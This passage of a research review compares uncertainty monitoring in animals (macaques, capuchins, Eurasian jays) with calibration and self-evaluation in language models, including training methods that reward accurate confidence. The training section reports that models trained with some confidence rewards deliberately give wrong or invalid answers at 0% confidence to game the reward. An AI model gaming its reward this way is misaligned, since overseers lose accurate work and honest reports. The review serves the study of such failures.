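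The argument does succeed against the simpler view that any animal that can tell the boxes apart and learn from rewards will automatically learn to decline. To support the stronger conclusion, researchers could measure how each species learns from food and timeouts in a task with no uncertainty response, then use those measurements to predict how often it should decline. If macaques declined much more selectively than predicted, and capuchins declined about as predicted, the species difference would be good evidence that macaques use something other than learning from food and timeouts.

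### Testing an Old World origin

If uncertainty monitoring first appeared in Old World primates after they split from the New World monkeys, other Old World species should have it and more distantly related animals shouldn't. The primate evidence is broadly consistent with this. Subias and colleagues give chimpanzees, orangutans and gorillas the same "high" rating as rhesus macaques. Lion-tailed macaques and Guinea baboons share the capuchins' "moderate" rating, but researchers have tested each in only one way. Lemurs, whose ancestors split from the other primates before New World monkeys did, get a "low" rating.

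The lemurs' rating comes from one study, which depended on the lemurs understanding transparent tubes. Some of the results behind the "high" ratings are also weak. Orangutans and gorillas could choose between a memory test that could earn them two grapes and a cup with one guaranteed grape. They tended to take the single grape when they lacked information, but in each experiment only one animal avoided tests when it had to choose before the test.

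The results from other animals are harder to reconcile with a late origin. Models without monitoring can explain why rats decline trials with difficult noises, but response competition can't explain the results of waiting-time tests, just as it can't explain bets placed after an answer. In a waiting-time test, the animal answers, then waits for a possible reward, and how long it is willing to wait indicates its confidence. According to a 2023 meta-analysis, *Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals*, researchers have used this method successfully with mice, rats and monkeys.

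Evidence from birds is mixed even within the crow family. *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* (Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the large-billed crows in Goto and Watanabe's 2012 study could judge answers they had already given but failed to judge their memory before the test. Western scrub-jays looked into tubes more often when they hadn't seen where the food went, after a delay, and when the food had moved. They seem to look for information more selectively than most of the capuchins in the tube tests.

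### Seven jays and a safe cup

Loconsole and colleagues tested nine Eurasian jays and analysed the results of seven, because the other two lost interest. The birds watched an experimenter hide their favourite food under one of two red cups and shuffle the cups. The cups swapped places once on easy trials and three or four times on difficult ones. The jay could lift one of the red cups or take its second-favourite food from a blue cup that always contained it. Each bird was meant to complete 44 trials of each kind.

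| Jay | Declined easy trials | Declined difficult trials | Correct on the difficult trials it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook | 7% | 43% | 64% |
| Dolci | 7% | 73% | 83% |
| Godot | 12% | 14% | 40% |
| Homer | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| Jaylo | 38% | 75% | 82% |
| Poe | 16% | 71% | 80% |
| Stuka | 11% | 37% | 34% |

Loconsole and colleagues counted Dolci, Jaylo and Poe as successes because they declined significantly more than half of the difficult trials. This criterion seems too strict in one respect, because a jay that strongly prefers the food under the red cup could decline fewer than half of the difficult trials and still decline the right ones. All seven jays declined more often on difficult trials, and six did so by at least 18 percentage points. Chinook's increase from 7% to 43% looks like a response to difficulty, even though she didn't meet the criterion.

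The jays could see how many times the cups were shuffled, so a jay could learn to take the blue cup whenever the red cups moved a lot, without checking whether it had lost track of the food. Loconsole and colleagues think this unlikely for the three successful birds, because they were right on at least 80% of the difficult trials they took. They argue that a bird following such a rule should have been at chance on those trials.

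This doesn't necessarily follow. A jay that declined most of the difficult trials at random would be as accurate on the rest as on difficult trials in general, which could be 80% if it was good at following cups. Forced trials would show how good it was, but the blue cup was available on every trial. Dolci's percentages correspond to taking 12 of her 44 difficult trials and getting ten right. She might have done almost as well on the other 32, or the 12 may have included more trials with three moves than with four.

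Godot provides the closest thing to a forced-trial comparison, since he took 86% of the difficult trials and was right on only 40% of those. If the other jays found the shuffles equally hard, the three successful birds must have chosen their trials well. But Godot may have been worse at the task, as Homer and Stuka seem to have been. Even at 40% accuracy, guessing was the better choice for him if he valued a waxworm more than two and a half times as much as a piece of cheese.

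Loconsole and colleagues also present the jays' results as filling a gap in the evidence on birds, because other birds had failed when they had to judge their chances before the test. But the jays saw the red cups and the blue cup at the same time, so response competition could explain their choices. A stronger version of the experiment would offer the blue cup after the shuffle, while a screen hid the red cups, and would leave it out on some trials.

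### How strong is the evidence from non-primates?

The 2023 meta-analysis combined 11 papers on pigeons, rats, large-billed crows and honeybees. On average, the animals declined the hardest trials about 30 percentage points more often than the easiest ones. Their chosen-forced advantage was about 6 points. Both effects were statistically significant. The researchers averaged the two into a composite score of about 17 points and concluded that these species can monitor their uncertainty.

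The 6-point advantage deserves more weight than the larger figure. An animal that has learned to avoid hard stimuli will decline them more often, so a large difference between hard and easy trials isn't very informative. Simple avoidance is less likely to produce the 6-point advantage, although the signal detection model described earlier for pigeons can produce one without monitoring. The researchers say they can't rule out lower-level explanations. They excluded the dolphin from the analysis because one animal was too small a sample.

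The studies varied so much that the average doesn't describe any particular species well. More than 90% of the variation in each measure came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Species didn't significantly explain this variation, but with only 11 papers divided among four species, the analysis could easily have missed a substantial difference in performance between pigeons, rats, crows and bees. The small number of papers also weakens its finding that performance wasn't related to brain weight or the number of neurons.

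*Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals* also reports that 82% of rats, 64% of pigeons and 38% of dogs passed tests of information seeking at least once, compared with none of the horses. Its statistical test compared these pass rates with an expected rate of zero, so almost any success counts as evidence, even if the animal was looking around at random. These figures therefore only weakly support the claim that the species monitor what they know.

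If uncertainty monitoring includes any internal signal that helps an animal avoid likely errors, a late origin in Old World primates seems unlikely, because too many distant relatives show some sign of it. A late origin is more plausible for a narrower ability, such as judging a memory before seeing the test and transferring that judgement to new tasks. The evidence for this ability is strongest in macaques, while crows and most pigeons have failed when they had to choose in advance. But one of Fujita's capuchins succeeded, so even the narrower ability may be older than the Old World primates, and species may differ in how readily they use it.

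### What a failure can establish

Most of these conclusions depend on a few trained animals. If researchers test seven animals and none passes, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 35% of similar animals would pass. With three animals, the limit is 63%. If all six macaques tested pass, the true share could still be as low as about 60%. These calculations also assume that the animals are a random sample of the species, and a small colony of capuchins in Georgia is not one.

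Still, none out of seven and six out of six would be very different results if both species had taken the same test. Small samples can reveal a large difference between species, but they are much worse at showing that a species completely lacks an ability, particularly when individuals vary as much as the jays did. Loconsole and colleagues suggest that some of their birds may have failed because of boldness, impulsiveness or the other food they received. They doubt that only some jays have the ability, but all jays could have it and still differ in how well it works.

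The number of trials matters too. If an animal is right on 81% of chosen tests and 75% of forced ones, researchers would need about 740 tests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting its 6-point advantage. A bird that shows no significant advantage after 100 tests may therefore be no different from the average in the meta-analysis. This doesn't apply to the capuchins that completed thousands of sparse/dense trials. Their failure to decline selectively under those conditions is about as well established as such a result can be, but we still can't tell whether the cause was monitoring, learning or motivation.

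A single success also calls for some caution. If ten animals without the ability each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Fujita's capuchin passed two different checks, which is much harder to explain as luck than one good score, and one real success is enough to show that a capuchin can have the ability.

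## Calibration and self-evaluation across model sizes

Tests of language models avoid some of the problems that make the animal results hard to interpret. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions, read its confidence in each answer as a number, and repeat the test on larger and smaller models. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. A 52B model has 52 billion parameters.

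Larger models are usually better calibrated, partly because they get more questions right. It is much less clear that they can pick out their own wrong answers.

### Four sizes of one model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four had the same design and were trained on 850 billion tokens of text. Apart from one brief experiment, the researchers used the models before any post-training, so size was almost the only difference between them.

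The first test used multiple-choice questions with lettered options. On BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt included a few solved examples. The 52B model was well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues plot the size trends as curves without printed values, so the 52B model is clearly better calibrated than the 800M model, but the exact difference isn't given.

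Replacing the last option with "none of the above" in MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, sharply reduced accuracy and made calibration much worse. Even the 52B model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples didn't help. A model can spread its probability sensibly over four answers just by comparing them with each other. To use "none of the above" well, it has to judge whether each answer is right on its own, and the models were worse at that.

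### Judging its own answers

A plain true-or-false question worked better. The 52B model saw either the correct option or a random wrong one and had to say whether it was true. The model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

P(True) applies the same question to the model's own answers. This is harder, because a model's own mistakes tend to be answers it finds plausible. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically stayed close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration. It did less for resolution, the ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, as measured by AUROC.

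The models also did better when they saw more of their own attempts. The researchers sampled five answers to the same question, showed the model all five, and asked it to judge one of them. If a model answers "Thomas Jefferson" twice and names three other presidents once each, the spread is evidence that it doesn't know. Seeing all five answers helped considerably on tasks with short answers but less on code and maths problems, perhaps because two correct solutions can look different.

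As a practical test, Kadavath and colleagues kept only the answers to which a model gave a P(True) above 50%. These were right more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. The researchers suggest that models' ability to check answers improves faster with size than their ability to produce them.

The Brier score, which combines calibration and resolution, didn't always follow this trend. It didn't improve with size on programming problems because the smallest models got almost everything wrong. A model that is right 2% of the time and assigns every answer a probability of zero gets an excellent Brier score of 0.02, even though its probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

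### Predicting success from the question alone

To train P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers from the model to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and recorded the share that were right. They then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict this share before answering. On new trivia questions, the larger models were very well calibrated, and the smallest ones less so.

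They also tested whether this ability carried over to other tasks. The table gives the 52B model's AUROC after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python functions together. Neither version had trained on maths word problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
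| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

AUROC on unfamiliar tasks generally rose with model size. Calibration generalized poorly to these tasks, and the models were mostly underconfident. The trivia-trained model already ranked arithmetic questions well, but training on arithmetic still cut its Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042.

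A high AUROC doesn't show that a model is judging its own knowledge, because the model might just recognise that some questions are hard for everyone. For example, multiplying two three-digit numbers is harder for anyone than adding two single digits. A similar concern applies to animals, which might decline medium boxes without consulting their own uncertainty.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models have information specific to their own knowledge by comparing two 12B models of the same design but different training text. They measured P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46.3% and B's was 40.9%. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 47.7% and A's was 40.8%. Each model therefore had some information specific to its own knowledge, but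 the averages differed by only about 5 to 7 percentage points.

P(IK) also depended on what was in the prompt. For a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the 52B model's P(IK) was 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article containing the answer before the question raised it to 78%, so P(IK) couldn't have been a fixed rating of each question's difficulty.

### How calibration error can fall without better self-knowledge

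Suppose a model always states 90% confidence. If it is right 60% of the time, its confidence is 30 points too high. If a larger version is right 88% of the time, the gap is only 2 points. If accuracy rose to 97%, the gap would widen again, with confidence 7 points too low. Resolution is zero in all three cases because the stated confidence never varies.

Something close to this happens in real models. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven models from three families to answer questions and state their confidence as a number. These are the results for two of the families on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

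| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |

Gemma's calibration error fell by nine tenths, but its AUROC stayed close to 0.5, the value for random guessing. Adding each Gemma model's calibration error to its accuracy gives roughly its average stated confidence, and the sums are 94%, 95% and 96%. The error therefore fell because accuracy rose while confidence hardly changed. Shen found the same pattern in all three families, with a median stated confidence between 80% and 100% at every size.

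Researchers can remove most of the calibration error without changing the model. Platt scaling uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts a model's stated confidence into its actual chance of being right. With 200 such questions, Shen cut the smallest Gemma model's error on ARC-Challenge from 0.687 to 0.030. The conversion keeps all the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't change AUROC, and the model's confidence still didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

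Initial training can also produce calibration without any separate ability to check answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Models from 0.5B to 70B parameters were reliably well calibrated before post-training, as long as they answered in a word or a sentence.

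According to one explanation of calibration, a model that gives 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time would predict its training text better if it lowered those probabilities, so training should close the gap. This requires the model to have some information about itself, because it must represent how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing, but it doesn't require the model to check an answer for mistakes.

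Scale seems to improve calibration much less when models write longer text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's uncertainty at each step of its own writing with how well it predicts human text. The mismatch shrinks so slowly with scale that reducing it to a tenth of its size would take roughly a ten-billion-fold increase.

Rising accuracy doesn't explain every improvement in calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable link between accuracy and calibration across BIG Bench tasks. Some large models also state lower confidence than smaller models in the same family. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025), the smaller models were severely overconfident when they stated a percentage, but the 70B model wasn't. Calibration didn't improve steadily with size in that study, though, and all the models were underconfident on one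 task and overconfident on another.

### Families in which resolution improves

In Shen's results, the Qwen2.5 family improved with size at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.655 on science questions and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA. An AUROC of 0.63 is of modest practical use. The 14B model got 21.5% of all TruthfulQA questions wrong. Among the 43.6% of questions on which it was most confident, it got 14.2% wrong.

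In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in a newer family, Qwen3. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and measured confidence from token probabilities, stated numbers, and hedging words such as "probably". Among the Qwen3 models, which ranged from 0.6B to 32B, larger ones were generally better calibrated and had higher AUROC. The 0.6B and 1.7B models were often close to guessing. The gains levelled off at larger sizes, and the 8B model was already competitive.

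When confidence was measured from hedging words, the trend in AUROC partly reversed, and small models seemed to judge themselves better than larger ones. Tao and colleagues traced this to small models that ignored the instructions. A separate model scored the hedging, and it tended to rate these badly formed responses as uncertain. Many of the responses were also wrong, so these ratings raised the small models' AUROC even though the models hadn't expressed uncertainty.

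The choice of measure may also explain why some studies find a stronger effect of model size than others. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how well several confidence measures cope with changes in wording. It found only a mild improvement with size, and the trend varied with the measure and the model. It attributes the clearer trends in earlier work partly to how few measures those studies used.

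### Five models from 3B to GPT-4.1

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that self-evaluation improves with size. It compares four publicly downloadable models with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not published. The models answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, 1,531 from MMLU and 1,000 from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions.

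The researchers scored confidence in nine ways. One was P(True) for a single answer, and two used the token probabilities of the answer. In the other six, the model produced four answers and then chose among them, judged them one by one, or did both. The table gives each model's best accuracy and best AUROC across the nine methods.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74%, 0.71 | 64%, 0.62 | 45%, 0.67 |
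| GPT-OSS-120B | 64%, 0.69 | 65%, 0.65 | 44%, 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62%, 0.73 | 52%, 0.69 | 32%, 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (about 4B) | 51%, 0.73 | 42%, 0.70 | 21%, 0.70 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 40%, 0.62 | 36%, 0.72 | 22%, 0.74 |

Larger models were mostly more accurate, but AUROC showed no systematic trend with size. Kapikiran and colleagues call their measure "calibration-AUC", but it depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so it measures resolution. With this many questions, chance could shift a figure by about 3 or 4 points either way, so many of the differences may be noise. Ministral's 10-point lead over the much larger GPT-4.1 on MMLU is probably real.

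Picking the best method for each model hides some large differences. With plain P(True), GPT-OSS-120B had an AUROC of about 0.5 on all three datasets, while Qwen3.5-9B scored between 0.66 and 0.73. But the token probabilities of GPT-OSS's answers gave an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74, so the model contained a useful signal that its P(True) scores didn't reflect. This resembles the distinction in animals between having a signal and having access to it.

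"None of the above" was also more useful here than in 2022. The models couldn't select it, but the researchers used its probability as a sign of doubt. For GPT-4.1 and Ministral, this raised AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. A model may therefore choose the option too rarely and still give it more probability when its own answers are bad.

One weakness of the study is that GPT-OSS-120B graded all the answers, including its own. Another is that the models came from different families, so differences in training could cancel out an advantage of size.

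### Larger models make subtler mistakes

A flat AUROC could also hide an improvement. Suppose a small model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Thirty are about things that were not in its training data, and its confidence on these is always lower than on the questions it gets right. The other ten are about popular misconceptions, and its confidence is no better than chance at separating these from the questions it gets right. Its AUROC is then 0.875.

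A larger model has learned the thirty missing facts but still repeats the ten misconceptions. It gives a right answer higher confidence than a misconception 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the small model. Its AUROC is 0.7, which is lower than the small model's even though it is better at detecting misconceptions, the only kind of mistake both models make.

Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Smaller models' answers were easier for models of all sizes to judge. Larger models were also better at judging the same answers, which suggests that this ability improves with size. But judging another model's answers mainly tests knowledge of the subject. If each model judges its own answers instead, both the judge and the difficulty of the task change with model size.

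Psychologists use a measure called the M-ratio, which is meant to separate how well a subject's confidence tracks its accuracy from how well it does the task. In a two-choice task, d′ ("d-prime") measures how well the subject tells the alternatives apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the subject's does. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, and it equals 1 when confidence uses all the information available for the answer. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the meta-d′ framework for AI systems whenever possible, but notes recent challenges to the view that the M-ratio is independent of task performance.

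*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) objects that an open question doesn't offer two alternatives. If researchers treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the alternatives, the ratio is near 1 however the model behaves. The two positions are compatible, but they leave studies of free-form answers without an agreed way to correct for accuracy. Instead of this ratio, Cacioli measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is removed by knowing the model's confidence.

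### Predicting success on coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

All the models overestimated their chances of success, though most predicted their successes better than chance. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were not less overconfident or better at predicting which tasks they would solve. Claude models improved on both, but from a low starting point, and most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

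In a second experiment, a model could accept or decline nine coding contracts in a row, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although it didn't get better at predicting success, as measured by AUROC. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

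Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models 499 multi-step software problems and asked for a new estimate after each step. Only four of the ten were significantly better at separating successes from failures after finishing than after the first step. The Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models did no better than the others. GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the results may not apply to later models.

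Results also depend on what a model has to predict. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to predict features of their own output, such as whether they would refuse a question or find it difficult. The models generally did poorly, and greater size didn't consistently help. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to list everything they knew about a topic, and checked whether they recalled too much, too little or the right amount. All the models tested could recall the right amount once they were large enough. Knowing when a list is complete may be easier than predicting one's own behaviour, because the model can use the items it has already recalled.

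### What else changes with size

The main comparisons differ in which abilities improved as models became larger or more capable:

| What improved | Where |
|---|---|
| Calibration and resolution | The four models of Kadavath and colleagues; Qwen3 in Tao and colleagues; Qwen2.5 in Shen |
| Calibration, with little or no gain in resolution | Gemma 3 on science questions and the Llama models in Shen |
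| Accuracy, with no trend in resolution | The five models of Kapikiran and colleagues |
| General capability, with no trend in calibration or resolution | Llama and GPT on coding tasks in Barkan and colleagues |

Resolution improved most clearly within single families, where the models have the most in common. This suggests that size helps, at least up to a point, and that differences between families can easily outweigh it. But even within a family, larger models use more computing power and may differ in training data or post-training, so we can't be sure that parameter count itself caused the improvement.

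*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tests language models' knowledge of relations between things. The largest models it tested were the best calibrated, but the newer Gemma 3 models were less accurate and worse calibrated than the original Gemma family.

Models of nearly the same size can also differ a lot. Cacioli compared four models of 7B to 9B on trivia questions, using token probabilities to measure confidence. The least accurate, an 8B Llama model without post-training, was right 48% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.85. The most accurate, a 9B Gemma model, was right 63% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.76.

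An earlier version of Cacioli's study reported that confidence was less informative in more accurate models. However, the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed to recognise correct answers inside longer sentences. After the grading was corrected, the pattern weakened on the trivia questions and disappeared on a second set.

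## Training experiments on model confidence

Researchers can test the effect of training by measuring one model's confidence before and after training it in a particular way. This is more direct than comparing models of different sizes.

These experiments show that training can greatly reduce a model's calibration error. It is less clear whether training gives the model new information about its mistakes or teaches it to report information it already had. A similar question applies to the pigeons that showed a chosen-forced advantage only after thousands of trials.

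### Why predicting text favours calibration

During its initial training, a model predicts each token of a text and receives a penalty called log loss, equal to −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

Suppose a phrase appears many times in the training text, followed immediately by "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. If the model gives "yes" probability q, its average loss is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

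| Probability given to "yes" | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.592 |
| 80% | 0.500 |
| 95% | 0.640 |
| 99% | 0.929 |

The loss is lowest at 80%. A model that assigns 99% to "yes" has a slightly lower loss whenever the word is "yes", but each "no" adds 4.6 to its loss, which more than cancels the gain. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule.

Training a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one pushes it towards certainty. If "yes" is right 80% of the time and the model answers "yes" with probability q, its average reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which is highest when q is 100%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models on tasks with checkable answers, and expects the resulting models to be overconfident.

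A low log loss guarantees at most that a model's token probabilities match how often those tokens appear in text like its training data. It does not guarantee that the model's statements about itself are accurate. If 70% of the people who write about a topic repeat a misconception, a well-calibrated model gives the misconception a probability of 70%. When a text contains the words "I'm 90% sure", the model learns to predict what the writer would say, which depends on the writer's knowledge, not the model's.

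A model can therefore have good token probabilities and still state its confidence badly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the 7B Qwen2.5 model, before any post-training, to state its confidence when answering HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. The model got 39.7% right, and its calibration error was 0.53, so its average stated confidence must have been about 93%. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54.

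Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in models without post-training, including Qwen models, but they measured confidence by how often a model repeated an answer. They argue that training should produce this kind of calibration when the model can predict its own answers from the question alone.

If this explanation is right, calibration should suffer when a model reasons step by step, because the model can't tell what it will answer until it has worked through the problem. On maths problems, models without post-training were well calibrated when they answered immediately and underconfident when they reasoned first. On school maths problems, the most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but too many of the repeated attempts ended in a different answer for the model to be well calibrated.

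### Post-training since GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early evidence that post-training harms calibration. On a subset of MMLU questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, so lower accuracy probably wasn't the cause. But the comparison covered only one model and one set of questions, and it didn't include a measure of resolution.

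Studies from 2025 found the same problem in many, but not all, newer models. Most of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be miscalibrated were overconfident. They also compared three versions of one Mistral model. The original version and one trained to imitate example responses were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the responses people prefer. Imitation training uses log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, while preference optimization doesn't use one, so the kind of post-training seems to matter.

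Post-training can damage calibration badly, but the damage is often easy to repair. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a calibration error of 25.2% for an 8B Llama model after imitation training and preference optimization, and 21.2% for GPT-4o. Using models without post-training as a guide cut these errors to 5.4% and 7.0%.

Tao and colleagues found the opposite effect in Qwen3. The post-trained versions had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than the base versions, at every size and for all three ways of measuring confidence. For stated confidence this isn't very surprising, since a model that has only learned to predict text may start out badly calibrated, as Qwen2.5 did. But the token probabilities improved too, so post-training doesn't always harm calibration.

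Some of the overconfidence may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in this format, so those studies could not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

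Rewarding a model only for correct answers can lower its calibration error on the training task and still leave it overconfident. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 this way on HotpotQA, its calibration error on that task fell from 0.53 to 0.37 as its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but it now stated a confidence of 90% to 100% almost every time. On six other question sets, where accuracy barely changed, its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

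In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found a similar pattern in three models trained on maths. Calibration error on maths fell in all three, but on other tasks it rose from 0.34 to 0.48 in one model and from 0.44 to 0.53 in another, and hardly changed in the third. So the concern from 2023 still applies to reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, especially on tasks outside the training set. However, these were 7B and 8B models, and outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's comparison on a larger commercial model unless the company gives them access to a version without post-training.

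### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it also depended on the model's stated confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

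If a model has a probability p of being right and states p as its confidence, its average reward is p². This average is therefore highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its confidence accurately.

Training needs both the correctness term and the Brier score term. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Even with a reward for correctness, the Brier score term can be too strong. The table shows the average reward for an accurate statement of confidence under four schemes.

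| Reward | 20% chance of being right | 50% chance | 80% chance | Deliberately wrong, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Brier score alone | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Correctness and double Brier score | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Correctness and log loss | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0 |

With log loss, a model gets more reward for a deliberate mistake than for a real attempt whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues showed this in a small guessing game in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and had to predict the next one. The model trained with log loss nearly always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

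The version with log loss didn't collapse on HotpotQA, where it was only slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the version with the Brier score. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) have since found that models deliberately answer some questions in practical datasets wrong when the reward encourages it. They also worked out which rewards avoid this problem. With the Brier score, the confidence term must not have more weight than the reward for a correct answer.

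### Results on HotpotQA and other tasks

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the 7B Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model lacked information it needed for those altered questions, which resemble Hampton's trials without a sample. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a number for its confidence.

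| Version of the model | HotpotQA: accuracy, AUROC, calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy, AUROC, calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7%, 0.54, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.54, 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0%, 0.50, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.50, 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.69, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.68, 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved both calibration and resolution with almost no loss of accuracy. The reward made more difference than the written analysis. Without the analysis at test time, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA was still only 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write an analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

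Calibration on the other datasets was much better than before but still poor. When asked the same question more than once on these datasets, the model sometimes gave incompatible answers with confidences that added up to more than 100%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on RLCR by training models to produce a distribution over several answers instead of a single answer with one confidence score.

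RLCR also worked when Damani and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5 on 15,000 maths problems. On maths, the model's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.7%, its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.67, and its calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.10. On other tasks, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 50.9%, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.60, and calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.25.

In two other models trained on HotpotQA, RLCR mostly improved calibration on that task. Compared with correctness-only training, it cut calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 in a 7B OLMo model and from 0.36 to 0.23 in an 8B Qwen3 model, but AUROC reached only 0.58 in both.

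### An independent test in 2026

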